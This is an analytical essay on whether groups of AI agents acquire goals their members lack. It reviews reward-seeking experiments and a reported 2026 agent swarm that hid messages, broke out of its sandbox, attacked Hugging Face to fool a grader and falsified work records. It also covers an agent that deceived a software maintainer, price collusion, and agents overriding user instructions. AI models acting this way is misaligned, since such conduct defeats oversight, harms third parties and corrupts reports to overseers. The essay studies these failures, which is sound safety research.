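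Other developers train the sub-agents instead. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), another survey, describes a search agent that gathers documents for a frozen model. The agent's reward is the frozen model's accuracy with those documents minus its accuracy with documents from an ordinary search. If the frozen model answers 50% of questions correctly with the ordinary documents and 62% with the agent's, the average reward is 0.12. The agent gets no reward for a persuasive but misleading document, because the developers know the right answers. Where they don't, they might have to reward the agent for satisfying the orchestrator, and then being persuasive would increase its reward.

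Whole-tree training may see limited use because it makes each sub-agent's effect hard to measure. Suppose a tree's score is the average of 100 sub-agents' independent scores. A change in one sub-agent moves the tree's score by only a hundredth as much as it moves that sub-agent's own score, while random variation in the tree's score is a tenth as large as in a single sub-agent's. Detecting whether the change helped therefore takes about 100 times as many runs as it would if each sub-agent received its own score. Training could easily miss group habits that are only weakly useful. This difficulty also gives developers a reason to reward sub-agents for their individual contributions, which creates other incentives.

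### Habits that spread beyond their training

OpenAI trains its leading models to work in teams. For some training samples, it turns on a tool that lets a model start a few sub-agents, give them parts of the task and exchange messages with them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in rare cases agents found ways to communicate during training without the tool. Often an agent left a note for itself in a shared system, and another agent found it, realised that others were around and began using the same system to collaborate. OpenAI gives an invented but representative example in which an agent hides a message in a web address, giving its answer to question 12 and asking for the answer to question 19.

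OpenAI believes this started as generalisation from training with the collaboration tool. In its view, the models had learned that working with other agents helps, and applied the lesson where they were supposed to work alone. To see how the behaviour developed, OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning from a training run that contributed to the model behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level during the run, but the rate of the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

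The rise is good evidence that training strengthened the habit, but weaker evidence about how it started. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems also increased during a run, and OpenAI found cases where such probing earned a reward. An agent that tries every available system when it gets stuck might discover message-passing without any training in teamwork. Training a similar model without the collaboration tool would help separate the two explanations. An independent assessment by METR and Redwood Research didn't address the question because it excluded the earlier training incidents.

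If agents volunteer answers to strangers, that favours OpenAI's explanation, because they may well have learned to do so on shared tasks. An agent with a separate task gains by asking others for answers but not by giving them, so training on separate tasks should reward asking much more than answering. Training on shared tasks rewards both. But the agents could also have picked up ordinary helpfulness from human writing or from their training as assistants.

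Why models coordinate without permission affects what to expect from other models. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation writes that this behaviour would be less worrying if it came largely from training as sub-agents than if models had learned it as a general strategy for succeeding at tasks. Agents from Anthropic also coordinated without permission in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains sub-agents in a similar way, and that confirming this would help show how readily different kinds of training produce the behaviour.

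Anderson expects different kinds of group training to encourage different faults. Fully cooperative training may make agents too willing to abandon their own task for one the group gives them. It also rewards short messages, because agents have limited text and time, and people may find those messages harder to read. If developers reward each agent for its apparent contribution, agents may let others do the work, claim credit dishonestly or hide what they did so that nobody else can take the credit. Competitive training may teach agents to exploit others and to hold on to their current goal so firmly that they become harder to correct.

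Most of this is prediction, since the only group training Anderson could find in public information was sub-agent training. There is some evidence about competition. In Vending Bench Arena, where models run rival simulated businesses, Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed cartels. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left out both for Claude Opus 4.8. This suggests that competing in a market was not enough to produce the behaviour, which fits the earlier finding that collusion between buyers depended on the model and hardly at all on the market.

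Adding a grader that punishes such behaviour may not solve the problem. Anderson points out that as long as the behaviour still helps a model earn reward, training can favour versions of it that the grader doesn't detect.

### Goals that components bring with them

A model can also bring a goal into a tree from training that had nothing to do with groups. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies models that try to satisfy their grader, the automated process that scores their work. It measures this reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour depends on what the model believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to spot in ordinary use because, when the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves the same way as one that does what its developers want.

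Højmark and colleagues therefore invented documents in which the grader and OpenAI's leadership wanted different things. They trained each of two copies of a model on thousands of these documents, which included news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Putting these claims in a prompt instead might have led the model to treat the choice as a test. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and breaking it to finish a programming task.

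The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from an early and a late stage of the same training run. These are the shares of attempts in which they broke the promise:

| | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

Further training widened the gap from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version sometimes acknowledged in its reasoning that the grader would reward something other than what the developers wanted, and chose what the grader would reward anyway. Højmark and colleagues had also tried the method on three models that they trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which one each model had been trained to please, which makes the o3 result more convincing. But the o3 run included no safety training, so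 the result may not hold for the models that people use.

It may not hold for every model trained by reinforcement learning, either. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The variety of the training could matter, since *Physics of RL*, an analysis of a simple mathematical model, suggests that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Working out what the grader rewards helps on every task, whereas a trick for one kind of task helps only on that kind. In the mathematical model, with enough variety, reward-seeking comes to dominate even if it is very rare at the start.

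If all the components of a tree are copies of a reward-seeking model, the whole tree may work towards the grader's approval. The tree inherits that goal from its components, so running one alone should reveal it. But this check could easily miss the goal, because reward-seeking depends on context. A model might reason about graders while fixing software but never in conversation. An investigator who asked the component a few ordinary questions would find nothing and might wrongly conclude that the tree's goal was emergent. The test has to give the component the same inputs it had inside the tree, including anything that made the job look like a graded task.

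Models may also have goals beyond their current task. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, describe how GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions could affect later training. It might avoid a bad action because training could reinforce it and make similar actions more likely. In these examples, GLM-5.3 seems to be protecting goals that it thinks its developers share. A component that reasoned this way about a goal its developers didn't share could bring a long-term aim into a call tree that runs for only a few minutes.

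### Why Hugh is different

Nobody grades HCH's answers or adjusts the copies of Hugh according to how well the tree performs. Hugh may want to please whoever asked the question, and he has the human reflex to hide evidence against his answers. But he hasn't made millions of attempts at tasks while a training process strengthened whatever behavior scored best.

A tree of trained models could therefore go wrong in ways that HCH would not. If it hid errors from its users, reward-seeking would be an obvious possible cause. Even a joint strategy that neither component could carry out alone, like stamping and skipping, might exist only because training had rewarded the whole tree. That would be a serious finding about the training method but much weaker evidence about HCH, where a harmful goal would have to come from the messages people pass on or the way they divide up questions.

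Training could also remove what the worry about HCH depends on. In Wentworth's scenario, ideas start to evolve when a copy of Hugh ignores his question and sends an urgent message instead. A model that does this will usually lose reward, so training makes the behaviour rarer, and a message that no component sends cannot evolve. The worry also assumes participants who can recognise an important argument, improve it for the next reader and persist when someone blocks them. A model that returns its plan instead of its answer may not be able to do this. OpenAI is now building training environments that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. If this works, its swarms should be safer, but also less informative about how an argument could affect a tree of people.

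Some of the versions of HCH that Christiano thought people could build are closer to trained models than others. Max-HCHᴬ, which learns from the human's ratings, is much like a sub-agent trained to satisfy its orchestrator, and is under the same pressure to persuade. HCHᴾ, which only predicts the human, is most like a model trained purely to imitate people. The iterated amplification experiments described earlier also rely on imitation. A model trained by imitation tends to copy habits about as often as they appear in its examples, whether or not they help the model succeed. But if developers keep only the successful examples, habits that go with success become more common.

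A tree of models trained purely to imitate people would match the motives of the people in HCH better than a swarm trained for results. But developers use reinforcement learning because it makes models better at long, difficult tasks. The models with the most human motives may therefore be too weak to show what a tree of capable people would do.

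## Did the agent swarms of 2026 overturn the null result?

Until the summer of 2026, the recorded failures of language-model groups were mostly cases of confusion. Then in July, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, organised themselves, and broke into Hugging Face's servers. The agents weren't a call tree, and they started out less well-meaning than the people in HCH. But together they did something that nobody had assigned to any of them, so it matters whether the group had acquired a goal that its members lacked.

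### What happened in July

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and meant each to work alone. Each task names a weakness in a piece of software, and the agent must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Many tasks were faulty because the named weakness could not lead to the flag. Some of the agents that got stuck found security flaws in software they all used, which let them leave messages for one another and reach the internet.

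Three investigators from Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, later spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the main message board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 decided its task was impossible and asked other agents for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents were copies of one unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

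The agents attacked Hugging Face to find a way to cheat without failing the test. They had soon worked out what their flags must be without doing the tasks, but some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would also check how they had obtained the flag. They were looking for private data on Hugging Face that might show how this grader worked. In fact, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and any of them could have passed by handing in the flag. OpenAI points out that days of collective effort did not improve their scores.

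### How the agents organised themselves

About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes, and the new agent took over the research and soon became a leading coordinator. METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, with its share falling from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July as other coordinators emerged.

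Agents that accepted these assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator. That result is compatible with a true share of about 17% to 48%, or roughly 200 to 575 of the 1,200 agents. These chains of delegation somewhat resemble call trees, except that the agents at the bottom had their own tasks and could refuse the work.

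Some agents risked their own task for the group. Certain experiments could wreck the run of any agent that tried them, so recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent agreed even though it had a very large budget. It worried about throwing away its own chance, but others urged it on, and it decided, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." But the agent that first proposed this kind of experiment cancelled its own minutes before finishing, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

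Working habits also spread through the board. On 9 July, one agent set up a personal mailbox and announced it, but no other agent ever used it. Five hours later a second agent, apparently unaware of the first, had the same idea because the main list had become too long. This time other agents copied it, and by the end of 13 July more than 19,000 messages had used mailboxes. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posed as another, agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. A later set of agents rediscovered the board and learned the method from the signed messages.

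### A goal of the group, or a goal its members shared?

Leech and Fraser (2026) give the boldest reading in *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack*, describing a society of AIs with a group identity, its own dialect, a merit-based hierarchy, and members who sacrificed themselves. They also say agents treated the board as an authority, apparently on a par with OpenAI's own instructions. In *Import AI 472*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) worries more generally that agents that build their own ways to communicate will find it easier to develop misaligned goals of their own.

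OpenAI's records contain cases of agents taking up goals from one another. One agent paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions covered only the test's own target. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. A different agent noted in its reasoning that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. The "GO" message resembles those that Christiano fears could turn a participant, though the agent that received it was already close to exceeding its instructions and may have needed little persuading.

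The best evidence for a group goal is how much the agents helped one another. An agent that cared only about passing its own task should have read the others' discoveries, left the dangerous experiments to them and offered little in return. The investigators didn't notice any such free-riding. Agents often shared discoveries from which they could not benefit, and several acknowledged this in their reasoning.

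But much of this behaviour came from the individual agents. On 8 May, four days before the first note that OpenAI found from one agent to others, an agent in training got stuck on a spreadsheet task because it could not open some linked files. According to OpenAI's technical report, it tried to break through the shared software to reach them. On 13 May, another agent searched Hugging Face for a missing file, using a login token that somebody had left exposed. The report mentions no help from other agents in either case. These cases are the closest thing on record to running a component alone, and they show on a small scale the behaviour later seen in the swarm.

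The message boards also look like the product of a tendency in each agent. Before PHASEONE10841 posted its request, other agents had been using a different board for about five hours, and PHASEONE10841 knew nothing about it. OpenAI had unknowingly wiped an older board when it rebuilt the software on 6 July, and agents made a new one within days by a different method. If a single group had done all this, it would look like a group protecting its goal by finding another route. Since the agents seem to have had the idea separately, it is more likely that each of them was inclined to look for company when it got stuck. (They may have learned this in training, since the research model trained while an earlier board existed.)

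Frustration also explains which tasks the agents discussed. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Each of these tasks was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task. This suggests that the group consisted mainly of agents that could not succeed honestly. It is weaker evidence about what happened to them after they joined, because an agent with an easier task might have finished before it found the board.

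The reasons agents gave for joining the attack were mostly about their own tasks too. An AI system classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
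| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or strengthening the group | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. If the labels are roughly right, most of the agents had the same private aim and cooperated because one good method of cheating would work for all of them. Similarly, neighbours who each want to get to work might clear a snowed-in road together without the group having any goal of its own.

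The agents' responses to obstacles support this reading. The coordinator sent some agents into Hugging Face's network to look for a connection to the test, and it seemed to lose interest in the attack when they found none. After Hugging Face shut the agents out, some waited to see whether access would return, and one reported to the board that this line of work was no longer viable. Others went back to attacking OpenAI's own systems. Many runs had ended suddenly on 12 July, so we can't tell how hard the full group would have fought to keep its access. The agents apparently treated the attack as a means they could drop, and they kept trying to fool the grader by other routes.

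Even as a means, the attack was new, because OpenAI had not assigned it to any agent. Many agents joined only after others had found a way in. This resembles the hospital example, where nobody set out to suppress complaints. But the copies of Hugh who compared hospital policies meant well and did not see the harm they were doing, whereas the agents in the swarm could see the harm in the attack. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

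The self-sacrifice is harder to explain by private aims. Agents that had already seen their flag wrongly thought the grader would fail them for it, so they believed they had little to lose by volunteering, and recruiters used this argument. That belief partly explains the self-sacrifice, but not why the agents cared about helping at all. The investigators observed a general inclination to help peers, which an agent could have all along without showing it until it met some. If so, the aim of strengthening the group was inherited, and the board only gave agents a chance to act on it.

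### Did the agents hide what they were doing?

A group of agents with its own agenda would have good reason to conceal it from the people who could stop it. At least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in altering the records of their own work, and about 7% falsified small parts of them. But in the cases that METR describes, the agents' stated purpose was always to fool the automated grader. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents reasoning about how to avoid being caught by people, and the clearest examples concerned Hugging Face and other outsiders. The agents also seemed uninterested in altering their written reasoning, where many of them discussed their cheating openly.

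However, they were no more inclined to report it. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead. The swarm seems mostly to have ignored the people in charge of it, which is a safety problem but does not require a plan to deceive them.

The agents also overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. One proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. Such poor coordination makes a single well-organised mind an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a group goal.

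Some agents refused to take part, including one that saw others breaking into Hugging Face. Another wanted to send a researcher a polite email asking for access to a private dataset, using email credentials from a system the agents had broken into. It asked the board for consent or a veto. An agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and the agent that proposed it obeyed. So the group sometimes restrained its members, but such restraint was rare. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in.

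All of this depends on records that nobody could read in full. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and left most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the swarm. They found that these copies tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and worried that this made the agents look more honest or better coordinated than they were. The review also stopped at 13 July, although the agents broke further into OpenAI's systems over the following week. David Krueger, who studies AI safety at the University of Montreal, said that dozens of independent people should have had as much time and access as they needed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website as a message*).

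The investigators also lacked the most useful comparison. Their main set of transcripts came from agents that had used the board, so they could not see how far agents that had not used it went with equally impossible tasks. They also could not rerun the research model on messages from the board, because OpenAI had deactivated the model. Without one of these checks, nobody can say how much the group contributed to the behaviour.

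### The wiki and the British test

Later discoveries suggest that the July swarm was not a freak event. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found that OpenAI's agents had used DseWiki, a nearly dormant German wiki about programming, as a message board for about two months. Nolan reports that agents made more than 15,000 edits, sharing tips for cheating, hacking and hiding their actions from human monitors. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 self-chosen names, though one agent could have used several. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it.

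The wiki is a cleaner test of what happens when someone blocks the channel. According to the programmer Simon Willison's timeline, agents began posting on 24 May, and a moderator cleaned up the pages on 2 June. Activity rose sharply on 16 June. On 19 June, agents responded to the deletion of their pages by making backup copies, and one posted directions to a copy in case the original disappeared. The edits stopped on 22 June, probably because OpenAI had shut the agents down.

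Keeping a channel open in this way is goal pursuit, as it was in the office with the unread weekly report. But the clerks would have been glad to see the report discontinued, while every agent that used the wiki had a reason to want it kept. An agent that needs a page to finish its own work has a reason to copy it even if the group has no goal.

The list of sites kept growing in September. Fortune (2026) reported that agents had reached 12 more websites, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers who were still finding places where agents had gathered. The additional sites show that the habit is common among these agents, but they are weaker evidence about emergent goals, because most of the public evidence is messages without the reasoning behind them.

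Agents from another company behaved similarly in a British government test. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models in 122 runs of a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used these.

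Most of the trouble came from one agent that tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered taking on a new identity. This is persistent goal pursuit with deliberate deception of people, and the agent apparently acted alone, so such behavior doesn't require a group. In the July swarm, by contrast, an agent had vetoed even a polite email to a stranger, though the comparison is loose because the models and tasks were different.

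AISI concludes that the agents were trying to finish the challenge they had been set. A faulty prompt led some of them to believe they could not do so within the rules, but others misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve it properly. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, read the prompt and thought the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any, which would also mean that their goal came from the task.

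### How close was the swarm to a call tree or to HCH?

The July swarm had several of the features that shallow call trees lack:

| | July swarm | Typical call tree | HCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | A board that any agent could read and write | Requests go down and answers come up | The same in weak HCH; strong HCH adds direct messages and a common memory |
| Persistence | Many agents ran for days, and their messages outlasted them | A call usually ends with its answer, though code may keep the text | Each consultation starts afresh in weak HCH; the memory lasts in strong HCH |
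| Generations | Possibly more than a hundred | Few, unless the root keeps quoting old answers | No limit |
| Orchestration | Agents assigned work to one another, and programmers planned none of it | Programmers or a model higher up decide | Each Hugh directs the copies he consults |
| Training | Reinforcement learning, partly while an earlier board existed | Mostly separate, before anyone connects the models | None inside the tree |

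The swarm is closer to strong HCH in its channel and persistence than to any call tree described so far. A message on the board could reach hundreds of agents at once, not just one parent. The board was active for about 120 hours up to the end of 13 July, so an idea that took an hour to pass from one agent to the next could have gone through about 120 generations. If each holder passed the idea on to 1.2 others on average, it would reach 1,200 copies in 39 generations.

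This system did have enough copying for ideas to evolve, and one false belief spread widely in it. The belief that a grader would check how agents obtained their flags shaped most of the group's work, from the self-sacrifice to the attack. An agent could find out that the belief was false only by handing in its flag, which ended its run before it could tell the others. Agents that held the belief stayed and kept spreading it. Nobody intended this selection, which makes it a real example of the kind of process that worries Wentworth.

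But the belief did not turn into anything like an agent. It began as a sensible reading of a research paper and changed little as it spread. The other ideas known to have spread widely, such as mailboxes and signatures, were useful tools. This is mild evidence that ideas don't easily acquire goals even when they have room to evolve. The evidence would be stronger if someone had searched the 70,000 messages and files for an idea that had acquired goals, and if the swarm had run for longer than a few days.

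The biggest difference between the swarm and HCH is their members. Hugh means well and would presumably have reported that his task was impossible, but many of the swarm's agents were already trying to cheat when they found the board, and reinforcement learning had probably taught them to. The swarm is therefore evidence about how connecting slightly untrustworthy components can lead to something much worse.

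The copies of GPT-5.6 Sol that read the transcripts for the investigation often managed large call trees of nested sub-agents. Their known failures were familiar ones. One copy missed a large amount of data while preparing a graph, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators caught none of them lying but were not confident that they would have noticed a lie. The null result for call trees therefore held here too, even though the same model had cooperated with the swarm when it had a board to write on. However, nobody tested the null result any harder than before.

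### What remains of the null result

There was no known record of a group of language models carrying out a harmful project that no person had given it until July 2026. It is also hard to argue now that a group of models can do no more harm than its members could separately. METR's investigators believe the board reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, because some of the experiments required one agent to wreck its own run while others recorded the result.

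It is still true, more narrowly, that no one has shown in any of these cases a harmful goal arising among components that had no leaning towards it beforehand, which is what the worry about HCH requires. The agents' willingness to give up their own tasks for the group comes closest to a counterexample. Someone would have to give the research model the same messages outside the swarm and see whether it made the same choice to settle whether it is one.

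## Do controlled experiments find groups behaving worse than their members?

The investigators of the July swarm couldn't tell how far the same agents would have gone alone. Laboratory experiments can make that comparison by giving the same task to one model and to a group of its copies. Anderson points out that a group can do worse either because contact with the others makes each member worse or because the group as a whole behaves worse than any member would. An emergent goal would be an example of the second, and tests of the separate members could miss it.

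### Organisations of agents

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single models with teams whose members had different roles and a common goal, using 12 business tasks. Ten tasks asked for a consulting proposal and came from real cases that US federal agencies had brought against companies. One of these asked how a regional bank could raise its profits, a goal that led Countrywide Financial to a $335 million settlement over discriminatory lending. The remaining two tasks asked for software, such as a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

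With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams produced better business results than single agents, but less ethical ones. A model graded the ethics of the proposals against Anthropic's published principles for Claude. People who rated 74 of the proposals also found the teams' work less ethical, giving it an average of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for single agents. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but this explained only about 22% of the gap in the model's grades.

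The records suggest how the teams came to act less ethically. A manager split up the work, and the agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did them without considering ethics. Agents with broader roles raised concerns, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent planned to recommend as much misinformation as possible because misinformation attracted more views. It asked another agent for approval, and that agent approved the plan despite having written a more balanced method itself.

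This is the best experimental support for the worry that harmless questions can add up to a harmful search. In the hospital example, the danger was that nobody who scored a single clause of the plan would see what was wrong with the whole. Here the members who saw most of the plan did object, and the team finished it without them. The user had assigned the goal of making money for the client, so working around an objector isn't evidence of an emergent goal, even though it looks like goal pursuit. But the team did ignore limits that a single agent would have respected.

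The effect depends on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consulting tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis task, but it stayed at 0.14 on the news recommendation task. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap, and GPT-4.1 scored poorly even when working alone. Better models may not solve the problem, though. *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026) reports that teams did worse than single agents on most of its safety tests and that the gap didn't appear to narrow as models became more capable.

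Peer review and a group chat did not reliably close that gap. *Aligning AI Teams* concludes that agents need to know the safety goals of the whole system and have the authority to pursue them. Christiano's defence against persuasive attacks makes this difficult, because a copy of Hugh who sees only ten words can't know much about the system's goals. He also has little authority, since the copy above him can ignore his answer.

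### Cooperative agents that stop asking permission

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that two agents that are each willing to wait for human approval when alone can both act without it when together. The proof concerns a mathematical model and involves no language models.

In the version with one agent, the agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for a human to decide. Acting has some value $u$ to the human, which may be negative, and switching off is worth 0. The agent doesn't know $u$. The human does, but sometimes makes mistakes, and approves the action with probability $1/(1+e^{-u/\beta})$, where a larger $\beta$ means more mistakes. The agent is corrigible, in the narrow sense used here, if it expects waiting to be at least as good as acting or switching off. If its beliefs about $u$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation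 $\sigma$, this is true when

$$|\mu| \leq \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

An uncertain agent gains by asking the human, who can stop a harmful action, but a confident agent expects the human's mistakes to outweigh the value of the advice.

Suppose that two agents each control an advertising campaign for the same firm, and both want what is best for the firm. Each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other to be worth −0.48. With $\sigma$ and $\beta$ equal to 1, the limit is 0.5, so either agent would wait if the other had switched off. If both campaigns run, they share a budget and are together worth $0.4u_1 + 0.6u_2$.

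Suppose the first agent expects the second to launch without asking. If the first agent also launches, it changes the firm's result by

$$z = (0.4u_1 + 0.6u_2) - u_2 = 0.4(u_1 - u_2).$$

The first agent expects $z$ to be 0.4 × 0.96, or about 0.38. The variance of $z$ is 0.32, which lowers the limit to 0.16. The agent's expectation is now above the limit, so it launches, because the manager might run only the other campaign if it waited. The second agent reasons the same way, and both launching is the only outcome in which neither agent would gain by changing its own choice.

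The problem disappears if the two campaigns together are worth the sum of their separate values. Then $z$ equals $u_1$, each agent faces the same choice as it would alone, and both wait. Agrawal and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of agents, but they regard additive values as the exception.

This result resembles the worry about HCH in that nobody planted a bad goal and neither agent would refuse to wait by itself. But the example depends on the agents disagreeing about which campaign is good. If both held the first agent's beliefs, the same calculation would lead the first to ask the manager and the second to scrap its own campaign. Copies of Hugh start with the same beliefs, so they would have fewer such disagreements, although copies who had read different material could still develop them.

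### Agents as tools and as peers

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they treat one another as tools, sending a clear request and getting a clear result back, but do much worse when they have to treat one another as long-lived peers with their own goals. Weak HCH and most call trees use agents only as tools, while strong HCH also allows them to interact as peers. Good behaviour in call trees is therefore weak evidence about strong HCH.

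In one of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold the same product, bought at the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. One warned that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without the channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

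The agents were told to make a profit, and they came up with collusion themselves as a way to do it. The buyers that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied colluded only when their prompts encouraged it, so the absence of collusion without such prompts doesn't extend to every market. Anthropic doesn't report how an agent would set prices against rivals run by a simple program, which could show whether each agent was already inclined to collude.

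Another experiment gave three copies of the same model incompatible jobs. Each had to rewrite a shared program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. They soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down rival processes, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. Each agent kept finding new ways to pursue its goal when the others blocked it, but that goal came from its instructions.

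Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, whereas most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Some of the Mythos 5 truces came only after one agent had locked out the others. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest between the languages, and the losers gave up the jobs their users had given them. Nobody had told the agents to settle anything by contest. The rule they made up was fairly harmless, but it shows that agents can agree among themselves to set aside their users' instructions.

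The clearest group effect in Anthropic's tests did not involve a bad goal. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as candidates for a job. Facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of episodes, and groups of the other models in 17% to 36%. Agents either kept their own facts to themselves or gave way once the others seemed to agree. This fits Wentworth's claim that groups with shared aims still struggle to find out which contribution matters.

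Identical agents can also harm one another by having the same idea. When Anthropic asked a group of them to run jobs on a system with limited capacity, the agents flooded it with automatic requests. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. No agent had to intend this outcome. HCH could have a similar problem if its copies shared a limited resource, since every copy is the same person.

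### Ideas that researchers planted

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead an agent to pass them on. They planted an idea in one member of a six-agent team assigned to write software, and let it message the others. The ideas ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over humans. They counted an agent as infected if its memory file clearly promoted the idea at the end.

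Harmless ideas generally spread more easily than harmful ones. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. In one run, Gemini agents dropped their work, wrote a program that copied their manifesto into other files, and tried to send a command to the cloud service that hosted them. Agents sent such a command in only one run in 20.

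To test whether an idea could spread further, Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced an infected agent to a fresh one and let them talk. They then wiped the conversation, so that the idea survived only if the new agent had saved it in a file, and introduced that agent to another fresh one. They repeated this for up to ten steps. Ideas containing an instruction to perform an action, such as deleting a user's files, spread in about half of these meetings. In the earlier formula, $m$ is the chance of infection per meeting multiplied by the number of agents each carrier meets. With a chance of about 50%, such an idea would keep spreading if each carrier met more than two uninfected agents.

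The broader ideologies often changed as they spread. One began as praise for America's technological ecosystem and ended as a reminder that the agents depended on the type of computer they ran on. In some chains, the text spread just as well after losing its ideology. So selection for spreading doesn't by itself preserve a goal, let alone produce one. The ideas that kept their content often told each agent to copy part of the text word for word, which Christiano's short messages would make difficult.

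Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a brief warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune to them, even to ideas the researchers had developed to overcome the warning. Some warned agents even persuaded infected ones to delete the idea. Hugh could read such a warning too. But a general distrust of unusual messages would have a drawback, because in Anthropic's voting test the groups already paid too little attention to a member who knew something the others didn't.

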